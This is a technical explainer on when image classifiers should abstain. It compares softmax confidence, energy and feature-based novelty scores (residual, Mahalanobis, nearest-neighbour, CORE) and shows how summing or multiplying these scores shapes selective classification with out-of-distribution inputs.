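# Combining softmax confidence with feature-based novelty scores to decide when a classifier should abstain

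## What must a rejection score separate, and why can a better novelty detector do worse?

In selective classification, a classifier gives a label only when its confidence score is high enough. Otherwise it abstains, and a person or a slower process handles the case. Much of the research on abstention assumes that new inputs resemble the training data, so the only errors to catch are misclassified inputs from known classes. In use, a classifier also receives inputs from classes it never learned, and any label it gives them is wrong. Some methods, such as the Softmax Information Retaining Combination (SIRC), therefore combine the usual confidence score with a second score that measures how unfamiliar the input appears in the network's internal features.

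### From an input to a decision to abstain

Take a neural network that sorts photographs into cat, dog and rabbit. Its layers turn each photograph into a feature vector z, the activations of the last hidden layer. A final linear layer multiplies z by a matrix of weights W and adds a vector b, which yields one number per class. These numbers are the logits:

v = Wz + b

The softmax function turns the logits into positive numbers that sum to one, and the network treats them as the probabilities of the classes:

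πₖ = exp(vₖ) / Σⱼ exp(vⱼ)

The classifier predicts the class with the largest πₖ. For example, logits of 2, 1 and 0 for cat, dog and rabbit give probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so it predicts cat.

To abstain, the system needs a confidence score S and a threshold t. It accepts the prediction if S is at least t and rejects it otherwise. Three scores come straight from the numbers above:

- The maximum softmax probability (MSP) is the largest πₖ, here 0.67.
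- The softmax entropy, H = −Σ πₖ log πₖ, measures how widely the probability spreads over the classes, here 0.83. It rises with doubt, so −H serves as the confidence score.
- The energy score is the log of the summed exponentials of the logits, log Σ exp(vₖ), here 2.41. In the original convention energy carries a minus sign, and low energy means a familiar input. *An Empirical Analysis of VLM-based OOD Detection* (2025) is among the works that flip the sign so that higher means more familiar, and the same convention applies here.

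MSP and entropy depend only on the differences between logits. Adding 8 to all three logits leaves both unchanged but raises the energy score from 2.41 to 10.41. The energy score therefore keeps information about the logits' overall size that the softmax discards, which is one reason to try it as a novelty score.

Part of the energy score's formula works against spotting mistakes. The score equals the top logit minus the log of the MSP, so at a fixed top logit, a less certain softmax gives a higher energy score. For example, logits of 5, 0 and 0 clearly favour cat, with an MSP of 0.99 and an energy score of 5.01. Logits of 5, 5 and 0 favour cat and dog equally, which lowers the MSP to 0.50 but raises the energy score to 5.70. In practice, a doubtful input often has a lower top logit too, so energy is still useful for spotting mistakes. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits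 Integration* (2025) also describes the two scores as the top logit plus a further term, which is negative for MSP and positive for energy. A negative term worked better for novelty detection with a ResNet-50d, and a positive one with a MobileNetV3.

### Three groups of input, two ways to divide them

An in-distribution (ID) input comes from the same distribution as the training data. The classifier labels some ID inputs correctly, and the ones it mislabels are ID errors. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from a class outside the training set, such as a photograph of a car given to the pet classifier. A blurred photograph of a cat is instead an example of covariate shift, and the classifier can still label it correctly.

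OOD detection, as most researchers test it, separates OOD inputs from all ID inputs. An ID cat image that the network misclassifies should therefore be accepted, just like one it classifies correctly. Misclassification detection leaves out OOD inputs and separates ID errors from correctly classified ID inputs.

Kim, Koo and Hwang (2021), in *A Unified Benchmark for the Unknown Detection Capability of Deep Neural Networks*, argued that detecting misclassified inputs and detecting out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs are one problem. In their "unknown detection" task, a score should rank correctly classified in-distribution inputs above both. Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data*, adopted the task and renamed it selective classification with OOD data (SCOD) to stress that the purpose is still to classify.

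The definition also needs the mix of inputs and the penalty for each kind of failure. The share of ID inputs among all incoming inputs is α. An accepted ID error has a penalty of β, an accepted OOD input has a penalty of 1 − β, and a correct answer has none. The selective risk is the average penalty over the accepted inputs. If a system accepts 80 correct inputs, 5 ID errors and 15 OOD inputs, the risk is 0.10 at β = 0.5 and 0.13 at β = 0.2, which penalizes accepted OOD inputs more heavily. The practitioner can choose β but not α, and usually has little information for estimating α before deployment.

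### A better detector that does worse

Here are eight invented inputs under two scores. Only the ID errors differ.

| Group | Score A | Score B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct ID | 9, 8, 7, 6 | 9, 8, 7, 6 |
| ID errors | 3, 2 | 7.5, 6.5 |
| OOD | 5, 4 | 5, 4 |

Score B is a perfect OOD detector because it ranks every ID input above every OOD input. Score A is a mediocre one because it ranks the two ID errors below the OOD inputs. But score A is better for deciding which answers to release. A threshold of 6 releases only the four correct answers under score A, but also releases two wrong ones under score B. The distance between OOD inputs and correct answers is the same under both scores, so score B's gain in OOD detection comes entirely from scoring the ID errors like correct answers.

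The standard metrics show the reversal. AUROC is the probability that a score ranks a random member of one group above a random member of another, so chance gives 50%. OOD detection compares each ID input with each OOD input, which makes 12 pairs. Score A orders 8 of them correctly, for an AUROC of 67%, and score B orders all 12 correctly, for 100%. SCOD compares each correctly classified input with each input that should be rejected, which makes 16 pairs. Score A orders all 16 correctly, for 100%, and score B orders 13 correctly, for 81%.

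FPR@95 sets the threshold so that 95% of the inputs that should pass do pass, then measures the share of the other inputs that also pass. With so few inputs, 95% means all of them. In OOD detection, score A needs a threshold of 2 to keep every ID input. Both OOD inputs also pass at that threshold, so its FPR@95 is 100%, compared with 0% for score B. If only the correctly classified inputs need to pass, score A admits no ID errors and score B admits both. A practitioner can set the threshold for passing correctly classified inputs using labelled ID data alone.

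AURC, the area under the risk-coverage curve, needs no fixed threshold. It accepts inputs one at a time, from the highest score to the lowest, and averages the error rates among the accepted inputs at each step. OOD inputs count as errors. Score A's first error is at the fifth input, and its AURC is 0.18; score B's is at the third, and its AURC is 0.28. Lower is better. Kim and colleagues prefer AURC for comparing different classifiers because AUROC measures how well a score separates each classifier's own mistakes, and those differ between classifiers. A poor classifier can get a higher AUROC than a better one if its extra mistakes are easy to detect. This objection doesn't apply when the classifier stays the same and only the score changes.

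Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, found the same flaw in the usual OOD protocol, where a score does better if it fails to detect ID errors. They propose leaving ID errors out when measuring how well a score finds new classes. OOD inputs are then compared only with correctly classified ID inputs, and score B's advantage disappears.

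### Energy against softmax confidence

The invented example closely resembles a result on real images. Xia and Bouganis (2024), in *Augmenting the Softmax with Additional Confidence Scores for Improved Selective Classification*, trained ResNet-50, a common image network, on ImageNet-200, a set of 200 classes that Kim and colleagues picked from ImageNet. The network mislabelled 19% of the ID test images. The OOD inputs were photographs of wild species from iNaturalist. The figures below are averages over five training runs. In every column, only correctly classified ID images should pass.

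| Score | ID errors, AUROC | ID errors, FPR@95 | iNaturalist, AUROC | iNaturalist, FPR@95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 90.41% | 52.13% | 94.23% | 33.21% |
| Negative entropy | 90.07% | 54.05% | 94.90% | 28.01% |
| Energy | 82.05% | 69.79% | 94.13% | 31.70% |

When Xia and Bouganis plotted iNaturalist against *all* ID images, energy beat MSP. The table shows that the two scores are nearly level on iNaturalist when only correctly classified ID images are included. AUROC for OOD detection is a weighted average, with 81% of the weight on separating correctly classified ID images from OOD images and 19% on separating misclassified ID images from OOD images. If the scores are level on the larger part, any lead for energy must come from ranking misclassified ID images above OOD images more often than MSP does.

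The same thing happens at the threshold that keeps 95% of all ID images. Under MSP, the lowest-scoring ID images are mostly errors, so the threshold must be low enough to accept some of them, and it accepts OOD images as well. Energy gives those errors higher scores, so the threshold can be higher. In SCOD, however, the errors should be rejected too, and energy accepts about 70% of the ID errors at the threshold where MSP accepts 52%.

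iNaturalist is an unusually clean case, though. Over all ten OOD sets in the study, the average FPR@95 against correct ID images falls from 41.30% with MSP to 32.64% with energy, which is a real gain in spotting novelty. Much of it comes from pictures that look nothing like the training set. On microscope images of colorectal cancer the rate drops from 30.28% to 5.00%. On classes chosen for their closeness to the 200 known ones it goes the other way, from 59.74% to 68.70%. Whether energy is worth its weakness on ID errors therefore depends on α, β and the kind of novelty that turns up. In the tests MSP gave the lowest risk where ID errors made up most of the cost, and other scores could overtake it as OOD inputs became more common or more costly.

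Kim and colleagues found a similar problem to energy's when they tried ReAct, a method that cuts off large activations to make OOD inputs stand out, on a larger network. AUROC for OOD detection rose from 83.1% to 85.5% on a set of everyday objects and from 83.3% to 86.3% on a set of scenes, though it fell on food pictures and near-neighbour classes. AURC worsened from 0.042 to 0.067 on the ID test set alone and from 0.586 to 0.618 on the joint task.

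Changes in training can produce the same conflict. Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, compared a network with standard training to one trained on images patched together from two sources, a technique called CutMix. CutMix slightly raised accuracy and improved the detection of handwritten digits as OOD inputs, but it made the ranking of ID errors worse. (Their joint AURC measures coverage as the accepted share of ID inputs, where Kim and colleagues use the accepted share of all inputs, so the two sets of figures do not compare directly.)

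### Why the softmax is good at finding mistakes

MSP has an advantage on ID errors because of how the network is trained. Standard training minimises the cross-entropy loss, the average of −log π for the true label of each training example. On average over the training distribution, this loss equals a constant plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of mismatch, between the true label probabilities given the input and the softmax probabilities, so lowering the loss brings the two closer. If they matched exactly, the MSP of an ID input would be the probability that the prediction is correct, and no other score could rank ID inputs better by that probability.

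Real networks only approximate this, and they are often overconfident. Overconfidence does little harm to a rejection score if the ranking of inputs stays the same, because a threshold uses only the ranking. Xia and Bouganis expected scores that ignore the softmax to be worse at separating mistakes from correct predictions, because they discard the class probabilities the network was trained to estimate.

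Other experiments support this for ordinary test data. Jaeger and colleagues compared methods from several research fields on ordinary test sets, corrupted images and new classes, and the plain softmax score performed best overall. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (Kalita and Singh, 2026) tested a score based on whether a prediction survives small changes to the image, such as a slight rotation or blur. In 201 evaluations, this score detected mistakes on clean images less well than MSP in every family of models. For convolutional networks with frozen weights, its AUROC was 0.057 lower, and it took 8 to 15 times the computation. It did better when something had distorted the softmax confidence itself, such as some kinds of image noise or a deliberate attack on the network.

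This reasoning does not cover OOD inputs. The loss constrains the softmax only on training data, and a picture of a car has no correct probabilities of cat, dog or rabbit for the softmax to approach. Novel inputs often get a low MSP, but nothing guarantees it. When Kim and colleagues showed their networks close-up pictures of textures, the probability tended to concentrate on a single class, forest.

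Softmax scores also mix up doubt between known classes with novelty. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, count this as a basic fault of uncertainty-based OOD detectors, since an ambiguous ID image is not OOD. This matters much less for SCOD, because an ambiguous image that the network would mislabel should be rejected anyway. The damage comes from OOD inputs that the network classifies confidently, such as the textures it labels as forest, and detecting them requires information that the softmax scores do not contain.

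## What do feature norms, residuals and distances add to softmax confidence?

The feature vector z can supply some of that information. It usually has many more dimensions than there are classes, and the last layer compresses it before the softmax. Several OOD detectors therefore measure how far z departs from what is normal for training images. Four such scores are common, and all work on a trained network without changing it.

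### Four scores from the feature vector

The simplest is the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of all activations:

‖z‖₁ = Σᵢ |zᵢ|

A large feature norm suggests that an input is familiar, assuming that a network responds more strongly to patterns it has learned than to others. Computing the score requires no training data or statistics derived from it.

The residual comes from Wang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *ViM*, who assume that the features of ordinary inputs lie close to a flat subspace with fewer dimensions than the whole feature space. They first move the origin to o = −W⁺b, where W⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of W, so that the logits become W(z − o) and the bias drops out. They then stack the shifted features of the training images as the rows of a matrix X and find the eigenvectors of XᵀX. The D eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues span the principal subspace. The others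 form the columns of a matrix R, and the residual is the length of the part of the feature vector that lies along them:

r(z) = ‖RRᵀ(z − o)‖₂

A long residual suggests an unfamiliar input, so the secondary score is −r(z). Xia and Bouganis set D to 1,000 for networks with more than 1,500 activations in the last hidden layer, and to 512 for smaller ones. ResNet-50 has 2,048 such activations, so 1,048 directions lie outside the principal subspace. Finding the subspace requires the features of the training images but not their labels.

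The Mahalanobis distance does need labels. It uses the mean feature vector μₖ of each class and a covariance matrix Σ that all classes share:

m(z) = minₖ (z − μₖ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μₖ)

Strictly, m(z) is the squared distance, which ranks inputs the same way. The score is −m(z), so an input counts as familiar if it lies near any class mean. The inverse of Σ gives more weight to directions in which training features vary little. If the variance is 1 along one axis and 0.01 along another, a step of one unit from the mean adds 1 to m(z) along the first axis and 100 along the second. The residual weights directions more crudely, giving full weight to every direction outside the principal subspace and none to those inside.

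The k-nearest-neighbour distance makes no assumption about the shape of the training features. It rescales every feature vector to length one and measures the distance from the new vector to the k-th closest one in a stored collection:

dₖ(z) = ‖ z/‖z‖₂ − z₍ₖ₎/‖z₍ₖ₎‖₂ ‖₂

Here z₍ₖ₎ is the k-th closest training vector, and the secondary score is −dₖ(z). The squared distance between two vectors of length one is 2 minus twice the cosine of the angle between them, so the score depends only on direction. Computing it requires no labels, but it does require storing training vectors and searching them for every new input. Xia and Bouganis stored 12,500 vectors, about 5% of their training set, and used k = 10.

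### Information lost before the softmax

If the weight matrix W maps a vector u to zero, then W(z + u) + b = Wz + b, so adding any multiple of u to the features z leaves every logit unchanged. Such vectors form the null space of W, which has at least L − K dimensions for L activations and K classes. For a ResNet-50 with 200 classes, that is at least 1,848 of 2,048 dimensions.

The softmax loses one more dimension, because it ignores any constant added to all the logits. If the rows of W are linearly independent, only 199 of ResNet-50's 2,048 feature dimensions have any effect on the softmax. MSP, entropy and every other score computed from the probabilities are blind to the rest. (Wang and colleagues describe the softmax as discarding the norm of the logits. More exactly, it discards their common offset, since doubling all the logits does change the probabilities.)

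Both losses appear in a small classifier with two classes and three activations, where W has the rows (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) and b is zero. The logits are the first two activations, so the third has no effect on them. If the training features vary widely along the first two axes and hardly at all along the third, then with D = 2 the principal subspace is the plane of the first two axes, and the residual is the size of the third activation.

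| Input | z | Logits | MSP | Energy | L1 norm | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 1, 0) | 3, 1 | 0.88 | 3.13 | 4 | 0 |
| 2 | (2, 0, 1) | 2, 0 | 0.88 | 2.13 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | (3, 1, 1) | 3, 1 | 0.88 | 3.13 | 5 | 1 |

Inputs 1 and 2 have the same softmax output, so no threshold on MSP or entropy can accept one and reject the other. Input 2 has a smaller norm and a longer residual, both of which mark it as less familiar. Energy also separates the two, because it keeps the common offset of the logits. But inputs 1 and 3 have the same energy, because they differ only in the null space. Input 3 is less familiar than input 1 by its residual but more familiar by its norm, so the feature scores conflict.

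If the nearest stored vector points in the same direction as input 1, the nearest-neighbour distances with k = 1 are 0, 0.55 and 0.31. Doubling input 1 to (6, 2, 0) keeps its distance at 0 but doubles its norm to 8 and raises its MSP to 0.98. The norm is therefore partly tied to softmax confidence, because larger features tend to give larger gaps between logits.

Wang and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers altered an image heavily while confining the change in its features to the null space of W. The altered image resembled no ID image, yet the network still classified it with high confidence. The same researchers proposed a novelty score based on the angle between the feature vector and the subspace orthogonal to this null space. When Wang and colleagues tested this score on pictures of textures, its AUROC was 95.5%, higher than that of any score they computed from the logits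 or the softmax.

The algebra shows only that feature scores *can* carry extra information. For these scores to help, novel inputs must also differ from familiar ones in the directions that W ignores, and ordinary training doesn't ensure this. The residual measures a somewhat different set of directions, those in which training features are small, and some of these may still affect the logits.

Some networks have no null space. For example, the vision transformer ViT-B/16 has 768 activations and, on the full ImageNet, 1,000 classes, so every change in z changes at least one logit unless the columns of W are linearly dependent. Feature scores can still help such a network because MSP and energy each reduce the 1,000 logits to a single number.

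Feature scores should be of little use for finding in-distribution errors. A photograph of an animal that could be a cat or a dog may have features of normal size that lie well inside the principal subspace, so nothing about it is novel. The ambiguity appears only when W maps those features to similar logits for the two classes.

### How the scores do alone

Xia and Bouganis measured each score separately on three networks trained on ImageNet-200. The table gives AUROC in percent. As in their other tests, the classifier should accept only the ID images it classifies correctly, and the OOD column is an average over ten datasets.

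| Score | ResNet-50, ID errors | ResNet-50, OOD | MobileNetV2, ID errors | MobileNetV2, OOD | DenseNet-121, ID errors | DenseNet-121, OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 90.4 | 91.5 | 89.6 | 91.9 | 90.3 | 91.9 |
| L1 norm | 48.1 | 79.2 | 53.6 | 82.2 | 36.9 | 63.8 |
| Residual | 47.6 | 58.4 | 42.0 | 40.4 | 46.1 | 70.5 |
| Mahalanobis | 50.0 | 61.5 | 44.4 | 42.5 | 57.0 | 73.6 |
| Nearest neighbours | 68.6 | 90.2 | 68.2 | 87.6 | 71.8 | 90.1 |

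The norm and the residual perform near or below chance at detecting ID errors, as expected. On DenseNet-121, the norm ranks a misclassified image above a correct one 63% of the time, so a rule that gives it much weight would favour mistakes. The nearest-neighbour distance does better than expected, because misclassified images tend to lie somewhat further from the training features than correctly classified ones. Its AUROC is about 70%, still far below that of MSP.

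No secondary score has a higher average AUROC than MSP on OOD inputs, even though all four come from methods built for OOD detection. The nearest-neighbour distance comes close on ResNet-50, and at the threshold that keeps 95% of correct images it accepts slightly fewer OOD images than MSP (39.4% against 41.3%). The residual does worst, and on MobileNetV2 its AUROC falls below 50%, which means that OOD images usually have shorter residuals than correctly classified ones. Its results closely track those of the Mahalanobis distance on all three networks, perhaps because both depend on directions in which the training features vary little.

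The averages hide large differences between kinds of novelty. These are the AUROC figures for ResNet-50 on each OOD dataset:

| OOD images | MSP | L1 norm | Residual | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classes close to the known ones | 85.6 | 52.3 | 44.3 | 68.3 |
| Everyday objects (Caltech-45) | 91.1 | 70.3 | 47.8 | 86.4 |
| Varied photographs (OpenImage-O) | 92.0 | 72.2 | 59.7 | 86.5 |
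| Wild species (iNaturalist) | 94.2 | 85.7 | 40.1 | 84.9 |
| Textures | 92.9 | 88.9 | 82.8 | 98.1 |
| Satellite images | 95.9 | 87.9 | 58.3 | 97.0 |
| Colonoscopy video frames | 95.8 | 77.0 | 38.1 | 94.8 |
| Microscope images of colorectal cancer | 94.9 | 97.3 | 53.9 | 99.1 |
| Random noise | 89.3 | 97.4 | 91.3 | 99.7 |
| Images chosen to fool a ResNet (ImageNet-O) | 83.3 | 63.0 | 68.0 | 87.4 |

The nearest-neighbour distance beats MSP on five of the ten datasets, with its largest gains on random noise and textures. At the 95% threshold, MSP accepts 36.6% of the textures, whereas the nearest-neighbour distance accepts 9.2%. Even the residual is useful on noise, where it accepts 20.9% of the images and MSP accepts 56.8%. All three feature scores are much weaker than MSP on classes close to the known ones. For example, a network trained on crickets produces features for a grasshopper much like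 those of a familiar insect, so the main sign that the grasshopper is new is that softmax spreads probability across the known classes.

The softmax score already catches many novel inputs, so a secondary score helps only with the ones softmax misses. A high average AUROC doesn't guarantee this help: a score with an AUROC of 60% can add more than one with 90% if the 90% score mostly catches the same inputs as softmax. Results for each score alone cannot settle how much a secondary score would add, but they show on which datasets it has an advantage over softmax.

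The results also depend on the training run. On colonoscopy frames, two standard deviations across the five ResNet-50 runs came to 13.9 points of AUROC for the residual and 1.3 for the nearest-neighbour distance. A practitioner who picks the residual because it worked on one trained network may find that it fails when the same network is retrained.

The residual's weak results contrast with those of Wang and colleagues, who used a network from Google's Big Transfer project and found the residual strong on textures. Xia and Bouganis also tested a Big Transfer network, ResNetV2-101, which classifies images into all 1,000 ImageNet classes. On seven OOD datasets, the residual averaged 85.6% and the Mahalanobis distance 89.6%, against 89.2% for MSP. On a standard DenseNet-121 with the same 1,000 classes, the residual averaged only 72.0% and the Mahalanobis distance 68.9%, so the number of classes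 cannot explain the difference. Xia and Bouganis suggest that it may come from how Big Transfer networks normalise their weights and activations during training. Even on ResNetV2-101, the residual performed at chance on ID errors, with an AUROC of 50.2%.

Wang and colleagues also found a limit of the residual on their own network, where it did worse on iNaturalist than on textures. They attribute this to the residual not using class information. It measures whether a feature vector fits the training set as a whole, but not whether the vector resembles any particular class. They argue that a score must take classes into account to tell one unfamiliar plant from a thousand familiar things.

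### A score for each class

Yang, Kim and Bahk (2026), in *CORE*, propose a secondary score that does so. It depends on which class the network predicts, and it uses the direction of a vector where the residual uses a length. They begin by splitting z into a part along the weight vector of the predicted class ŷ and a part perpendicular to it:

z∥ = (z·w_ŷ / ‖w_ŷ‖²) w_ŷ

z⊥ = z − z∥

Here w_ŷ is the row of W for the predicted class. Apart from the bias, the logit of that class depends only on z∥. Yang and colleagues also call z⊥ a residual, but unlike the residual defined above, it comes from a single weight vector and does not involve the principal subspace.

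Their main finding is that z⊥ tends to point in a characteristic direction for each class. To find the direction for class c, they average z⊥ over the training images with that label and scale the average to length one, which gives μ⊥⁽ᶜ⁾. For a new input, the secondary score is the cosine of the angle between its own perpendicular part and the direction for the predicted class:

S₂ = cos(z⊥, μ⊥⁽ŷ⁾)

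An OOD image may produce a large logit for "dog" and still have a perpendicular part unlike that of real dogs. In the three-dimensional example, the classifier assigns all three inputs to the first class, and their perpendicular parts are (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1). If the average perpendicular part for that class points along (0, 1, 0), the inputs' cosines with it are 1, 0 and 0.71. Inputs 2 and 3 are both less familiar than input 1 by this measure, which avoids the contradiction between norm and residual.

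CORE's primary score is energy. Energy and the cosine have different ranges, so CORE standardizes each using its mean and standard deviation on the training data, then adds them.

Yang and colleagues tested CORE in five settings, each with eight OOD datasets. In two settings, ResNet-18 and WideResNet-40-2 classified the small images of CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. In the other three, ResNet-50 and two transformers, ViT-B/16 and Swin-B, classified the full ImageNet. The table gives the average AUROC in percent for each component and for their sum. The last column gives the correlation between the two components on ID images.

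| Setting | Energy | Class direction | Sum | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 80.3 | 75.3 | 82.1 | 0.08 |
| WideResNet-40-2, CIFAR-100 | 77.2 | 76.3 | 80.8 | 0.49 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 82.0 | 84.3 | 86.7 | 0.32 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 79.3 | 82.3 | 84.3 | 0.07 |
| Swin-B, ImageNet | 84.0 | 88.2 | 90.7 | 0.06 |

The sum beats both components in every setting. Its average of 84.9% is the highest of the 17 methods compared, ahead of 83.6% for a variant of the Mahalanobis distance that first scales features to length one. That scaling alone makes a large difference, since the ordinary Mahalanobis distance averaged 74.5%. CORE had the highest AUROC on all three ImageNet networks, although SCALE matched it to one decimal place on ResNet-50. CORE also avoided the sharp drops seen in other methods, such as the nearest-neighbour distance, which fell to 44.8% on ViT-B/16.

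The class direction also improved other softmax and logit scores. Adding it to MSP raised the average from 79.2% to 82.5%, with gains ranging from 0.4 points on ResNet-18 to 6.2 on ResNet-50. Like other feature scores, it was less useful for very similar classes. For a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100 and tested on images from CIFAR-10, CORE reached 77.4%, below the 79.2% of energy alone.

### Does the perpendicular split explain the gain?

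Whether two perpendicular parts of z vary together depends on the data. Height and weight, for example, lie on perpendicular axes of a chart, yet tall people tend to be heavier. Yang and colleagues argue that the two scores work well together because they come from perpendicular parts of z, which makes their failures approximately independent, but the geometry alone does not guarantee that independence.

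The two scores do not come from separate parts of z. Energy uses the logits of all classes, and the other classes' weight vectors can overlap with z⊥. For input 1 in the example, the second logit is 1 and comes entirely from z⊥. Removing z⊥ would raise the MSP from 0.88 to 0.95 and lower the energy score from 3.13 to 3.05. The effect on energy is small when one logit is far above the rest, and grows when several logits are close to the largest.

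Yang and colleagues acknowledge this "cross-talk" and argue that neural collapse limits it. Neural collapse is a tendency, late in training, for each class's features to gather around a mean aligned with the class's weight vector, while the weight vectors spread out at equal angles. With K classes, the cosine between any two weight vectors approaches −1/(K − 1), which is about −0.001 for 1,000 classes. The weight vectors are then almost perpendicular, so nearly all of each competing weight vector lies in the space that contains z⊥. The cross-talk is small only if z⊥ is short, as it would be for an input close to its class mean but need not be for a novel input.

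The classifier does not always discard z⊥. ViT-B/16 has more classes than activations, so barring linear dependence, W has no null space and every part of z⊥ affects some logit. Adding the class direction to energy still gained 5.0 points on ViT-B/16, compared with 1.8 on ResNet-18, where W discards at least 412 of 512 dimensions. The direction evidently carries information that energy lacks, but on ViT-B/16 this is more likely because energy summarises the logits too coarsely than because W discards the information.

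The measured correlations are mostly low, which supports part of the argument. In two plots that include both ID and OOD images, Yang and colleagues report correlations of 0.30 for ResNet-18 and 0.40 for ResNet-50. They contrast these with 0.75 for NNGuide, which multiplies energy by a nearest-neighbour similarity. However, the 0.75 is for ResNet-18 only, where NNGuide's average AUROC was 81.5%, just 0.6 points below CORE's.

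Across CORE's five settings, lower correlation did not coincide with a larger benefit from combining. The sum improved most over its better component on WideResNet-40-2, which had the highest correlation, by 3.6 points. On ResNet-18 and ViT-B/16, where the correlation was below 0.1, the improvements were 1.8 and 2.0 points. Five settings are too few to establish a pattern, but they do not support the claim that low correlation makes the combination work. The benefit also depends on how well each component detects novelty and on whether the components fail on the same OOD images. A correlation computed on ID images cannot show whether those failures overlap.

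Adding the two scores lets a high one compensate for a low one, so the sum is not the logical "or" that Yang and colleagues describe, which flags an input if either score is abnormally low. For example, an input with standardised scores of 3 and −3 has a sum of 0, the same as an average input. To reject an input when either score is low, a rule should threshold the smaller of the two. The closest rule in their tests, a smooth version of the minimum, averaged 83.8%. The maximum, which rejects only when both scores are low, averaged 82.7%. The sum did best by allowing compensation, with an average of 84.9%.

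CORE's most practical advantage is that it needs little data. On ImageNet, Yang and colleagues gave every method about 1% of the training set, or 13 images per class. Using the full training set improved CORE by at most 0.8 points. CORE uses a single average direction per class, which is easy to estimate, whereas a nearest-neighbour search depends on how densely the stored vectors cover the feature space. On ViT-B/16, the nearest-neighbour distance scored 44.8% with 1% of the data, 37.0% with 10% and 77.8% with all of it.

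The small data budget also affects the ranking. ComboOOD, which adds a Mahalanobis distance to a nearest-neighbour distance, averaged 80.5% over the five settings in the main comparison. With the full ImageNet training set instead of 1% of it, ComboOOD averages 85.8% and CORE 85.3%. CORE still does better on all three ImageNet networks, but ComboOOD's large lead on CIFAR-100 outweighs that. The case for CORE is therefore strongest where training data are scarce or storage is limited.

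For SCOD, the study's largest gap is that it measures only OOD detection. Yang and colleagues count misclassified ID images as inputs to accept, so a higher AUROC could come partly from ranking mistakes higher. Energy is poor at identifying ID errors, and the effect of the class direction on them is unknown. It might help, because if the network labels a cat as a dog, the score compares the cat's perpendicular part with the direction typical of dogs, which the norm and the residual don't do, and a mismatch would lower the cat's rank. But the rest of the cat's features may also resemble those of dogs, in which case the score would reinforce the mistake.

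## What goes wrong when the scores are simply added or multiplied?

CORE adds its two scores, and most other detectors that combine a confidence score with a feature score either add or multiply them. Either way, a high value of one score can make up for a low value of the other, but adding and multiplying differ in how high the first must be.

### Straight lines and hyperbolas

Put the primary score S₁ on the horizontal axis and the secondary score S₂ on the vertical axis, so that each input is a point. A threshold t on a combined score C splits the plane into accepted and rejected inputs, with the curve C = t as the boundary. If C is just S₁, the boundary is a vertical line. Adding a weighted secondary score tilts the line:

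S₁ + cS₂ = t

Changing the threshold shifts this line without changing its slope. A change of one unit in S₂ always has the same effect as a change of c units in S₁, whether the input looks completely unfamiliar or the secondary score is only slightly below average.

The boundary of a product of two positive scores is a hyperbola:

S₁S₂ = t, or S₂ = t / S₁

When the scores are multiplied, only their relative changes matter, so doubling one cancels halving the other. This works badly when MSP is near the top of its range. If MSP equals the chance that the prediction is correct, a rise from 0.90 to 0.99 cuts the chance of an error from 10% to 1%. But the product rises by only 10%, and a secondary score about 9% lower cancels that gain. Xia and Bouganis plotted curves of constant product over the scores of real images and concluded that the product loses much of the separation between ID errors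 and correct predictions at high values of S₁.

Ranking by product also depends on where the secondary score has its zero. Suppose two inputs have (S₁, S₂) of (0.9, 10) and (0.6, 16). Their products are 9.0 and 9.6, so the second ranks higher. Adding 100 to both secondary scores adds no information about either input, but the products become 99.0 and 69.6, and the order reverses. The sum S₁ + cS₂ ranks the first input higher whenever c is below 0.05, with or without the extra 100. Its ranking depends instead on the units of S₂, so anyone who rescales S₂ must also rescale c.

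Negative scores cause a worse failure because multiplying by them reverses the confidence ranking. If two inputs have MSPs of 0.9 and 0.6 and both have a secondary score of −2, such as a negated residual, the products are −1.8 and −1.2, so the less confident input ranks higher. Anyone using a product rule therefore has to convert any distance into a positive measure of familiarity first, and the choice of conversion affects the ranking.

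Sums have a different weakness, which these three invented inputs show:

| Input | S₁ | S₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Correct ID | 0.80 | 10 |
| Confident OOD | 0.98 | 4 |
| ID error | 0.65 | 16 |

The sum ranks the correct prediction above the OOD input only if the weight c is above 0.03, and above the ID error only if c is below 0.025, so no weight does both. A secondary score of 16 is quite plausible for an ID error, because the feature norm and the residual carry almost no information about correctness. Any weight large enough to reject confident OOD inputs also reorders ID inputs by this nearly irrelevant score.

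The product fails on the same three inputs, with values of 8.0, 3.9 and 10.4. A boundary that treated secondary scores of 10 and 16 alike but a score of 4 very differently could get all three right, and SIRC's curve has roughly that form. Three chosen points do not rule out linear boundaries in general, and some proofs favour a linear rule under certain assumptions. How much harm a sum or product does in practice depends on the scores being combined.

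### ViM: a sum in the form of an extra class

ViM, short for virtual-logit matching, adds an imaginary "unfamiliar" class to the classifier. Wang and colleagues first compute the residual r(z), the length of the part of the feature vector outside the principal subspace. They then turn it into a logit for the new class:

v₀ = c·r(z)

The constant c is the average top logit of a sample of training images divided by their average residual. It puts the virtual logit on the same scale as the largest real one, since the softmax would otherwise drown a small residual among large logits. Finally, they apply the softmax to all K + 1 logits. The probability of the extra class is the novelty score:

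p₀ = exp(v₀) / (exp(v₀) + Σₖ exp(vₖ))

The real classes share the remaining probability, 1 − p₀. Dividing one by the other removes the common denominator, and taking logs gives

log(p₀ / (1 − p₀)) = c·r(z) − log Σₖ exp(vₖ)

The last term is the energy score. The left side always rises with p₀, so ranking inputs from the lowest p₀ to the highest is the same as ranking them from the highest to the lowest value of

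energy − c·r(z)

ViM is therefore a sum, with energy as the primary score and the negated residual as the secondary one. For the pet classifier with logits of 2, 1 and 0, the energy is 2.41. With c = 2, increasing the residual from 1 to 2 raises p₀ from 0.40 to 0.83 and lowers the combined score from 0.41 to −1.59.

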